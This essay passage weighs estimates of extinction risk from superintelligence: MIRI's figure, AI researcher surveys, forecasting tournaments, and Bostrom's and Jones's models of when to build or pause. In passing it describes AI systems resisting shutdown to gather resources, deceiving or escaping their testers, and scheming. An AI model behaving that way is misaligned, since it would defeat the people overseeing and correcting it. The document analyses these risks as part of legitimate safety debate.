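One answer is that 99% is less extreme than it sounds. People are more than 99% sure of many things, including some they have never checked. The usual way to show this is to convert probabilities into odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. To move from 5% to 95%, a person needs evidence that is 19 × 19 = 361 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Nine clues would be more than enough if each were twice as likely if catastrophe is coming, because 2⁹ is 512.

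But that works only if the clues are independent. Nine arguments that all assume training cannot shape an AI's goals would be little stronger than one. Another way to test confidence is to imagine making many equally hard predictions. Someone who is 95% sure should expect to get nineteen out of twenty such claims about unprecedented technology right. This test is harder on extreme sceptics than on MIRI, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million is claiming they could make a million such predictions and get only one wrong.

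The other reply, which a defender of MIRI's view made in a long exchange on LessWrong, is that the relevant questions are many but finite, and a person can work through them until each has a fairly confident answer. Those answers then limit which futures are possible. For example, he argued that if something can happen, and some process pushes towards it while nothing pushes against it, then it will probably happen eventually. Somebody watching the first living cells couldn't have predicted birds, but could have predicted that complicated organisms would appear. Similarly, if engineers have a 2% chance each year of solving a problem, nobody can predict the year in which they will solve it, but the chance that they solve it within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

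His opponent accepted this as a good reason to expect that somebody will build superintelligence, but pointed out that the same reasoning is also a reason to expect a safe one. Safe superintelligence is physically possible, plenty of people are working towards it, and hardly anyone is trying to make an AI that kills everyone. The defender answered that the argument had many more steps and would fill several books. So this reasoning supports great confidence that superintelligence will be built, but confidence that it will be lethal has to come from those further steps.

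### Neptune, Vulcan and two bombs

Scientists have sometimes been right to be confident about something nobody had seen. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it. Astronomers in Berlin searched where he told them to and found Neptune the same night, within about one degree of the predicted position.

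Le Verrier then noticed that Mercury's orbit was slightly off too. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, close to the sun, which astronomers named Vulcan. They searched for decades, and several thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit departs from the prediction because Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong near the sun, as Einstein showed in 1915. Le Verrier was using the same method as before, and he had an excellent record by then, but he couldn't have told from his calculations that this time the theory itself was wrong.

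Weapons designers have also been both right and wrong about untested bombs. The physicists who designed the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 were so sure it would work that the United States used it without testing a complete one. They were right, because they had measured how uranium behaves and the design was simple. In 1954 their successors tested a new hydrogen bomb, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons, and got 15. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would do almost nothing, but it fed the reaction.

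So the lack of a precedent doesn't rule out confidence. In the successful cases, people had a theory that had already passed exact tests on closely related things, and they extended it only one step further. In the failures, people felt just as sure, but one assumption that nobody had thought to doubt no longer held under the new conditions.

Some parts of MIRI's argument are better supported. To show that AI won't stop at human level, for instance, MIRI cites the board game Go. Within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Machines have also passed people and kept improving in other areas. The claim that training will leave a superintelligence with lethal goals has no such record. It relies on the analogy with evolution and on experiments with much weaker systems. Engineers have no measured quantity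 that they could carry over to the new case, whereas the bomb designers could use their measurements of uranium. Someone might understandably find the argument persuasive, but being 95% sure of it also requires being sure that it contains no mistaken assumption like the one the bomb designers made about lithium.

Yudkowsky can fairly answer that the unknown assumption might just as well be one that makes people feel safe. An unexpected error in the theory can make the outcome worse, as it did for the people downwind of the 1954 test. Confident sceptics about AI also have a poor record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviews the psychologist's public statements and finds that with each new generation of GPT models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker's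 underlying argument is that an intelligent system is always a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That may well be true, but it didn't enable him to predict where progress would stop.

### What the experts say

If nobody can check the answer, it is natural to ask many people who know the subject. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest such survey in late 2023. It got answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked the question about extinction in three versions, each to a different group.

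| Probability that the researchers gave to | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances wiping out humanity, or leaving it powerless in a way that is about as lasting and serious | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The median is the answer of the middle person, so half the researchers who got the general question said 5% or less. The mean is about three times as high because a minority gave very high numbers. A newspaper could report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, and both would be accurate. The Cosmos Institute essay's figure of about 14% matches the version of the question with a time limit.

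The answers are too inconsistent to be precise measurements of anything. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the group that read about "human inability to control" gave a median twice as high, probably because mentioning a particular mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Limiting the question to a century didn't change the median, though it should have lowered it unless people thought that any catastrophe would come by then.

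None of the versions includes MIRI's condition either, that someone builds superintelligence with present methods. A researcher who doubted that anyone would build superintelligence soon, or who expected better methods first, could answer 5% and still agree with MIRI about what present methods would lead to. The survey doesn't show how many respondents hold that view.

In a smaller survey by Severin Field in 2025, 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for one step in MIRI's argument, that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources. People may have good reasons for low estimates without knowing the term, but most of these experts can't have studied the argument and rejected it.

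The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, tried to get more considered answers. In 2022 it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity, had them debate in teams for months, and paid them for persuading one another. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster finally put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

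The debates hardly brought the two sides together. The institute tried again with an eight-week debate between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was about how quickly AI would transform the world.

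Some of the forecasts from 2022 can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to trust their low estimates of the risk a little less, but only a little, because the institute found no clear link between how well people did on the short-term questions and how much danger they expected in the long term. The institute has since set up a regular panel of experts who mostly predict developments in the next few years, so more forecasts can be checked.

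Surveys like these show that serious concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, and that MIRI's 90% is far above the usual answer even in the worried groups, but they can't show who is right. We trust a median forecast of an election or the weather because past medians turned out to be close to the truth. A chemist gets better at guessing the weight of a sample by checking each guess on the scales. Nobody has been able to check their guesses about superintelligence this way, so averaging 2,778 opinions removes the random differences between them but leaves any mistake that most of the researchers share.

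### Should anyone quote a p(doom)?

Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for a probability at all. He has called such figures rough log-odds, and thinks that forcing intuitions into that form can harm a person's own thinking. As early as 2008, he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities: "Numbers should come from numbers." He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

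Another participant in the discussion about p(doom) supported him by comparing such an estimate to an average, which doesn't show how many numbers went into it or how widely they were spread. Two people who both report an average of seven will assume they agree, even if their underlying numbers have nothing in common. The same participant avoids putting numbers in online posts because about half of the comments will then be about the number.

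Shlegeris disagrees. He thinks it is perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and "crazy" to talk about that risk and never give a bottom-line estimate. He finds it odd that Yudkowsky won't give one, because Yudkowsky is so opinionated about the answer, and in Shlegeris's view overconfident. But he doesn't consider the overall probability the most useful number. In his own work he mostly thinks about the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts, such as whether the AI is scheming, or whether a responsible company leads the field by three years. These estimates help him decide which kinds of future to prepare for. His biggest complaint about "p(doom)" is a common one, that it lumps together different outcomes.

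Yudkowsky's replacement question also has faults. It leaves unclear whose policy he means and whether several partial measures would count. One critic objected that it treats prevention as all or nothing, when any policy would leave some probability of extinction. A defender replied that if you ask how to mend a door and someone tells you to replace the hinge, you don't object that this might not work. That comparison suits people who think they know what needs fixing. Another participant answered that mending doors is much easier than predicting the future, and compared Yudkowsky's question to asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that, and a sensible adviser would have discussed what made peace more likely.

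MIRI's "upward of 90%" is hard to reconcile with the maxim of 2008, because its leaders didn't calculate the figure but took it from their own judgement, as Yudkowsky had warned against doing. They could reply that it is only a lower bound, a way of saying "very likely" that readers can't mistake for "quite possible". That is a sensible use of a number, and Shlegeris would presumably approve. But if MIRI can use a number this way, so can other people, and Yudkowsky can't dismiss their 10% or 50% as false precision.

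Other critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An estimate can be based on the frequency of similar events, as in car insurance, or on a tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters have only personal judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because the usual scoring methods barely punish exaggeration of small risks. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster always says 1%, the error adds an average of 0.000081, the square of the difference, to the forecaster's penalty under the most common method, the Brier score, so someone could exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still win a tournament.

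The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and calls p(doom) unfalsifiable. It contrasts the number with an estimate by John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before age six. If he had doubled that figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. But a 30% chance that AI will destroy humanity is compatible with both survival and disaster. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, for example that a certain kind of training produces deceptive behaviour.

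That criticism is much stronger against a 30% estimate of failure than against a 95% one. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence with roughly present methods and everybody is fine. The person who said 95% had given that result a 5% chance, and the person who said 30% had given it a 70% chance. The evidence would favour the second person by 14 to 1, and nearly everyone would conclude that MIRI had been wrong. If MIRI is right, nobody will be left to record it. The near-certain view is easier to refute than any moderate one, but the test comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence.

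The argument also doesn't show that governments can do without such judgements. The essay notes that they prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one, by paying for various measures and demanding visible progress before they spend more. But whoever decides how much to spend still has some idea of how likely a pandemic is, even if they never write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better supports giving a range than dropping the estimate. Someone who can't defend 30% against 50% may still be able to defend "between 10% and 80%", and can then honestly say that no evidence narrows it further. Muehlhauser's "more agnostic" seems to describe such a position.

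### An answer to every objection

Some critics call the case for doom unfalsifiable for reasons unrelated to numbers. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the people who expect catastrophe share no standard argument or text that they could answer. The three are not neutral, since they run a company that these people accuse of helping to destroy the world. But others with less at stake have the same complaint. The critic in the LessWrong exchange was worried that a community shares a strong belief in doom while implying that the reasons are esoteric, with many subtle claims that are each open to objection but will eventually convince you. The critic also recommended an essay on the subject by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. A case of this kind can survive any number of good criticisms, because each one refutes only part of it.

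Someone can be practised at answering objections and still be wrong. In *leogao's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer leogao describes talking to a man who said he had had thousands of similar conversations and could answer basically anything. leogao believed him, but realised that this didn't make him right. leogao had also been in the man's position, with so many replies prepared that nobody could easily find a hole in the argument, and had still left people unconvinced.

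It may be wise to stay unconvinced by an argument you can't refute. *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) gives the example of a clever engineer who hears a really good argument for terrorism. If he has never been fooled by an argument above his level, he may conclude that he ought to become a terrorist. Someone who has been fooled more often will reply that you can prove anything with arguments, and won't act on it. Most people can't check MIRI's reasoning step by step, so they have some excuse for doubting its conclusion even if they can't refute it. AI researchers can check it, so they have less of an excuse.

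MIRI's defenders have a reasonable answer to part of this. A true conclusion can depend on a complicated argument, and different people get stuck at different steps, so its defenders will need many replies. Part of the case also has to rest on logic, because nobody could survive running the decisive experiment. Yudkowsky has long objected to opponents who won't consider any argument until they see a particular kind of proof. But the defender on LessWrong admitted that outsiders have difficulty distinguishing a sound but complex argument from a community that has talked itself into something. Another participant added that a small, clever, insular group looks much the same whether it has found the truth or only attracted people already inclined to agree.

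Predictions about the years before superintelligence would help to separate the two. One critic of Yudkowsky says that his theory makes many claims about superintelligence but almost none about existing AI. Another thinks it did make one such prediction, which failed. MIRI used to stress how hard it would be to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, and by 2023 GPT-4 could tell them apart about as well as most people. Yudkowsky's side usually replies that the hard part was always making an AI care about good outcomes. The dispute over what MIRI meant would be much shorter if somebody had written down in advance which results would count as evidence for or against the theory.

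Probability theory does set a limit on how much a belief can absorb. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you expect to have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky himself taught this rule to a generation of LessWrong readers under the name "conservation of expected evidence". Suppose that he is 95% sure of catastrophe, thinks an important test has an even chance of catching a model in some serious deception, and would then be 97% sure. If the model passes, he has to come down to 93%, because

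0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.95

If he counts deception as bad news, he has to count honesty as good news, but the good news can be very small. Suppose he expected the model to pass nine times out of ten, and would have gone from 95% to 99% if it failed. Then a pass brings him down only to about 94.6%. MIRI makes roughly this argument when it says that it expected weak AIs to behave well and so learns little from chatbots that do. That is consistent with the rule, as long as MIRI really did expect it beforehand. The rule also implies that a long run of passed tests, on models closer and closer to superintelligence, should eventually change MIRI's mind a lot, unless it expected every one of those passes too.

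## Does it matter for decisions whether the risk is 20% or 95%?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask people to match their confidence before acting. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they write that somebody who can only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has far more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They add that people should still try to understand the problem, because a government that doesn't understand it will probably choose the wrong response.

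By the usual standards of public policy, a risk much smaller than 20% would be enough to justify substantial spending to reduce it. Economists commonly value preventing one American death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Charles Jones (2025) starts from this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and finds that, in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI makes sense even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue more generally that, by standard cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

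Governments should do far more than they do now to reduce the risk, whether it is 20% or 95%. The exact number starts to matter when a measure requires a large sacrifice, or when people have to choose between measures. Giving up superintelligence may require the largest sacrifice, because people would also give up the cures and wealth it could bring.

### One person's bet

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years if superintelligence is never built. If it is built and goes well, it cures ageing and this person lives 1,000 years. If it goes badly, the person dies at once. When the risk is r, building it now gives an expected 1,000 × (1 − r) years, which is 750 years at a 25% risk, 50 years at 95% and 10 years at 99%. Building it therefore gives more expected years than never building it as long as the risk is below 96%. By this calculation, the decision is the same at 20% and 95% but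 changes at 99%.

The result is so favourable to building largely because the example allows only two choices. Suppose that humanity can also wait ten years, and that safety research would halve the risk in that time. The person has an 80% chance of living through the delay, and on average would live nine of the ten years. The expected number of years from waiting is then:

9 + 0.8 × 1,000 × (1 − r/2)

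| Risk if built now | Build now | Wait ten years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 years | 729 years | 40 years |
| 25% | 750 years | 709 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 500 years | 609 years | 40 years |
| 95% | 50 years | 429 years | 40 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 413 years | 40 years |

Waiting is now the better choice at any risk above about 32%, so someone who believes the risk is 20% should build at once, while someone who believes it is 95% should wait. Even at 99%, waiting is much better than never building. But this depends on the ten years of research lowering the risk. If the risk were still 95% at the end, waiting would give about 49 years, slightly less than building at once. A pessimist who wants a delay for this person's sake therefore has to believe that research could make building safer.

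The example also leaves out most of what people care about. The person is betting eight billion other lives without their consent. Many parents would accept a risk to themselves that they would never accept for their children. Humanity would survive this person's death from old age, but a failed bet would mean that nobody is ever born again. Even for people who think only of themselves, the break-even risk depends on age. For someone with five years left, building at once is better than never building if the risk is below 99.5%.

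### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, works out this kind of bet in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison Russell and others make. About 170,000 people die every day, and he answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

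His simplest model also compares building now with never building. People have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine improved much less and people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

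He then lets people choose when to build, and here the starting risk has a large effect. In his model, each person has roughly a 1-in-40 chance of dying during each year that the launch is delayed. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Delay then saves more lives than it loses until the risk has fallen to about 19%, because removing a tenth of the risk saves fewer lives as the risk shrinks.

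This stopping point is the same for optimists and pessimists, who differ only in how long they think it will take to get there. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who puts the present risk at 20% should wait about eight months, and someone who puts it at 95% should wait 15.5 years. If research halved the risk every year, the waits would be 2.6 and 4.8 years.

If research makes no progress at all, the model implies that people should launch immediately at a 95% risk, because waiting achieves nothing and 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, which is still more than 40. At a 99% risk, it implies that they should never launch. Someone who believes MIRI's "upward of 90%" could therefore reach either conclusion.

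The advice to launch at 95% also depends on caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. When Bostrom counts each year 3% less than the one before, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, which suggests they value extra years less when they already expect many. Allowing for that also lowers the risk worth taking.

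Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once a company has a finished system that it can study before release. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly towards the capability and then pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He thinks they should base the length of the pause on test results, launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

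Bostrom's advice conflicts most directly with MIRI's argument over when to pause. He would pause once a system capable of superintelligence exists, and his plan depends on people being able to contain the system and learn the truth about it from tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that capable may already be able to escape or deceive its testers. If they are right, the most productive part of Bostrom's pause is also the most dangerous, and people would have to stop earlier.

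One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and found a mistake in it. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the best delay is about 31 years, not the 14 in Bostrom's table. The same reader then supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008.

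Thinking about humanity as a whole has an even larger effect. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) compares the danger from AI with the danger that something else, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity during the delay. If this other danger is 0.1% a year and research again removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, it is worth waiting until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, instead of 19%. Someone who starts at 20% would wait about 28 years, and someone who starts at 95% about 43, so both would support a delay lasting decades. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

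### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom mostly counts years of life, while Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with money. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has some chance of killing everyone each year it runs. He asks how long people should leave it on.

How long people should keep the AI running depends on how much they value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

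How long this takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra money declines as people get richer. Economists often assume that doubling someone's income adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich they already are. In that case, if the yearly risk is 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would only have to reach 5, and it is already 6, so they should never switch the AI on. A small disagreement about the risk can therefore reverse the decision.

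Jones also considers people whose satisfaction levels off toward a maximum as they get richer. At a 1% yearly risk, they should run the AI for only four and a half years, which makes them 57% richer and carries a 4% chance of extinction. In a second model, where the whole risk comes at once, they would accept at most about a 7% chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth.

People would accept a much higher risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk would rise from about 5% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives can directly make up for the risk of extinction, while extra money is worth less to people the more they have.

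The table compares the highest risks worth taking in several of these models, when the only choice is between building now and never building.

| What success brings, and how people value it | Highest risk worth taking | If the risk is 20% | If the risk is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | Build | Build |
| Bostrom: the same, but each later year counts 3% less | 44% | Build | Don't build |
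| Bostrom: 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | Build | Don't build |
| Jones: 10% growth, and each doubling of income is worth about the same | 35% | Build | Don't build |
| Jones: 10% growth, but satisfaction levels off | 5% | Don't build | Don't build |
| Jones: the same, and the death rate halves | 29% | Build | Don't build |

Raising the risk from 20% to 95% changes the decision in four of the six cases. In the first case, even a 95% risk isn't high enough to stop people building, and in the fifth, a 20% risk is already far too high. People who agree about the risk can also disagree about what to do, because they want different things from superintelligence or get tired of those things at different rates.

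Jones warns that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is much worse, and Jones says this could justify more caution.

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) adds the 2% growth that people could expect without the AI. In one case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and in another, people should no longer switch the AI on at all. He also tests a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause makes people better off in some cases, but in most it leaves them slightly worse off because they have to wait for the faster growth.

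### Who agreed to the surgery?

Bostrom's paper angered several people who had long admired his work on the risk of extinction. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the paper doesn't address consent. The people in Bostrom's models can't refuse the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström accepts that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he calls "a bit much", but he thinks builders should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

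He also doubts that the models describe what people want. He doesn't think ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks they would be more likely to find the question absurd. Their first reaction may not be their considered view, but a calculation that assumes people mainly want more years isn't a good enough reason to overrule it.

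A commenter pointed out another problem with the simplest model. Killing 97% of humanity for certain, to give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years, would score exactly as well as taking a 97% risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option horrible. But if they care at all about humanity's future, they should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

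Bostrom replied that he hadn't called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. He added that his other models include some of what the simple one ignores. He also wouldn't argue that it is correct to consider only the interests of existing people, though he thinks that perspective may be part of a better view. Bostrom writes in the paper that no particular policy follows from it. Häggström finds this too convenient, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

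On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer to the argument about the dying. They call "now or never" a false choice and compare rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because you feel uncomfortable at high altitude, when you could look for another way down. They recommend brain preservation as one alternative.

The case for relying on brain preservation instead of building superintelligence now depends on the risk. If the risk is 95%, building now gives a patient a 5% chance of a very long life. Anyone who thinks brain preservation has a better chance than that should prefer it, and it endangers nobody else. But if the risk is 20%, building now gives the patient an 80% chance, and hardly anyone thinks brain preservation is that reliable. The argument therefore gives people who already accept MIRI's estimate a good reason to wait, but it gives little reason to someone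 who puts the risk near 20% and cares only about their own survival.

Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that the technology for preserving people already works, but notes that almost nobody uses it. He also finds progress against ageing slow. If a breakthrough were in sight, he would favour a much longer wait. For example, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. Another commenter objected that Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in several ways but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he admits it could greatly change his conclusions.

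The two sides are closer in principle than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and Bostrom accepts that delay can be worthwhile. They disagree about how long to wait, which depends on the present risk, how fast people can reduce it, and whose lives count.

### Many small measures or one large one

Somebody who puts the risk at 20% can reasonably hope to reduce it gradually. Safety research might lower it a little, company policies a little more, and controls on exporting advanced chips might give everybody more time. No single measure has to solve the whole problem. Muehlhauser credits most of the concrete progress so far to people who worked on measures like these for years behind the scenes. But even modest measures can fail, as when California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024.

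Somebody who puts the risk at 95% will find this inadequate. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a slightly more careful company will probably still kill everyone. That person will most want a measure that stops companies from building superintelligence until people know much more about how to align it.

Two people can agree about what each measure would do and still choose differently. Suppose a movement can run only one campaign. It could promote a package of partial measures that would double the odds of survival, or it could work for a halt, which has a 30% chance of success and would lower the risk to 5% if it succeeded.

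At a 20% risk, the odds of survival are 4 to 1. Doubling them to 8 to 1 raises the chance of survival from 80% to 89%, a gain of nine percentage points. The halt would gain 15 points if it succeeded, but with a 30% chance of success its expected gain is only 4.5. At a 95% risk, the odds of survival are 1 to 19, and doubling them raises the chance from 5% to 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. The halt would gain 90 points if it succeeded, so its expected gain is 27. The person who puts the risk at 20% should therefore work on the partial measures, and the person who puts it at 95% should work on the halt.

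In practice the two campaigns needn't compete so directly. A government that tracks advanced chips to control exports has also begun to build what it would need to enforce a halt. But partial measures might persuade people that the problem is under control. The choice between the campaigns depends a good deal on how often each of these effects occurs, not only on the probability of doom.

The reasons behind a probability can also matter more than the probability. In an online discussion of MIRI's introductory essay, Shlegeris said that about three years of work with nearly human-level AIs, before much more capable ones arrived, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky didn't believe that methods tested on the weaker systems would keep working on the stronger ones. But he admitted that if a couple of extra years of testing were enough, the world could become safe through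 something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. Pessimists who think the main danger is haste should therefore want different policies from those who think no amount of testing will help.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who call the case for doom unfalsifiable, argued in 2024 that people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 80% stop being allies once a halt has serious drawbacks. Both groups can sign the same letters while a halt is only an idea. But if a halt would delay a cure for cancer by twenty years, the first group may decide that it is not worth the delay, while the second will still want it. Jones's limit of 29%, for an AI that doubles the length of human life, falls between the two estimates.

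Barnett is right about people who mainly want to live longer themselves. The alliance should last much longer among people who care about future generations, because even a 10% chance of losing the whole human future is much worse than a delay. Agreement also depends on what a halt would require people to give up. Six months without larger models is a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent ban, and the two people could easily agree to it.

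A pause could also create new dangers. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might push the work into secret military projects, or into the countries least willing to cooperate. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. An international ban might become permanent, and the system for enforcing it might grow into a tyranny. A commenter replied that several of these describe a pause that has failed, and that controls on nuclear and chemical weapons haven't led to world tyranny. The reply is fair, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. People can accept quite a high chance of a badly run pause if the risk from superintelligence is 95%, but they should be more particular about the design if it is 20%.

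### Does MIRI demand certainty?

Opponents of a halt sometimes accuse MIRI of refusing to accept any risk. Shlegeris makes the milder complaint that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. If MIRI did demand zero risk, its advice would be useless to anyone willing to accept a reasonable amount, and its estimate of the risk would hardly matter.

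Yudkowsky had already rejected this reading in 2022. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could do some crucial task, as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He didn't ask for a proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values, but he complained that nobody knew how to meet even the 50% standard.

Yudkowsky's willingness in 2022 to accept an AI that was only slightly safer than fifty-fifty is consistent with the statement that a fifty-fifty risk justifies an aggressive international response, because the two assume different alternatives. In 2022 he was thinking of an AI that people could use to prevent anyone else from building a deadly one. He believed that without it everybody would almost certainly die, so a 50% chance of losing a billion people would have been a great improvement. If governments can agree on a halt, the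 alternative is much better, and the same AI is much too dangerous to accept.

The highest risk worth taking depends on how dangerous it is to refuse. A company that says "if we don't build it, someone worse will" uses the same reasoning Yudkowsky did in 2022. The conclusion follows only if the company is much safer than its rivals and nobody can stop them all. MIRI rejects the company's argument because it thinks a careful builder would be nearly as certain to fail as a careless one.

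### Counting progress in bits

Someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival may see little point in work that would raise it to 2%. Yudkowsky proposed a way to think about such work in a post on April Fools' Day 2022, which announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The announcement was partly a joke, but he was serious in arguing that humanity clearly wasn't going to solve alignment and that people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity.

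Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log-odds of humanity's survival. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains this as a change of goal. If your only goal is for humanity to survive this century, and you believe that nothing you do will make that likely, it is hard to keep working. You could try to change your psychology, which is difficult, or talk yourself into hope. He would rather you aimed to increase the log-odds of survival, because you can still make progress towards that when survival is very unlikely.

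If p is the chance of survival, the log-odds, measured in bits, are:

log₂ (p / (1 − p))

Each extra bit doubles the odds. Going from 1% to 2% raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of about one bit. Going from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.06 of a bit. By this measure, the first improvement is about seventeen times as large as the second, although both add one percentage point.

The two improvements are worth the same to the people whose lives are at stake, because each saves an average of 80 million lives in a population of eight billion. Log-odds are more useful for measuring how much work somebody has done. When nearly everything is going wrong, a substantial achievement may hardly change the chance of survival, because many other things still have to go right. Near even odds, the same achievement could decide the outcome. One bit of log-odds raises a 1% chance of survival to about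 2%, but a 50% chance to 67%.

This measure can undervalue long shots if gains are averaged in bits. Suppose that survival has a 1% chance. One project would certainly raise it to 2%, a gain of one bit. Another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 20%, and otherwise does nothing. The second project is better because it gives an overall chance of survival of 2.9%, but its average gain is less than half a bit. The correct comparison requires working out the overall chance of survival for each project before converting it into bits.

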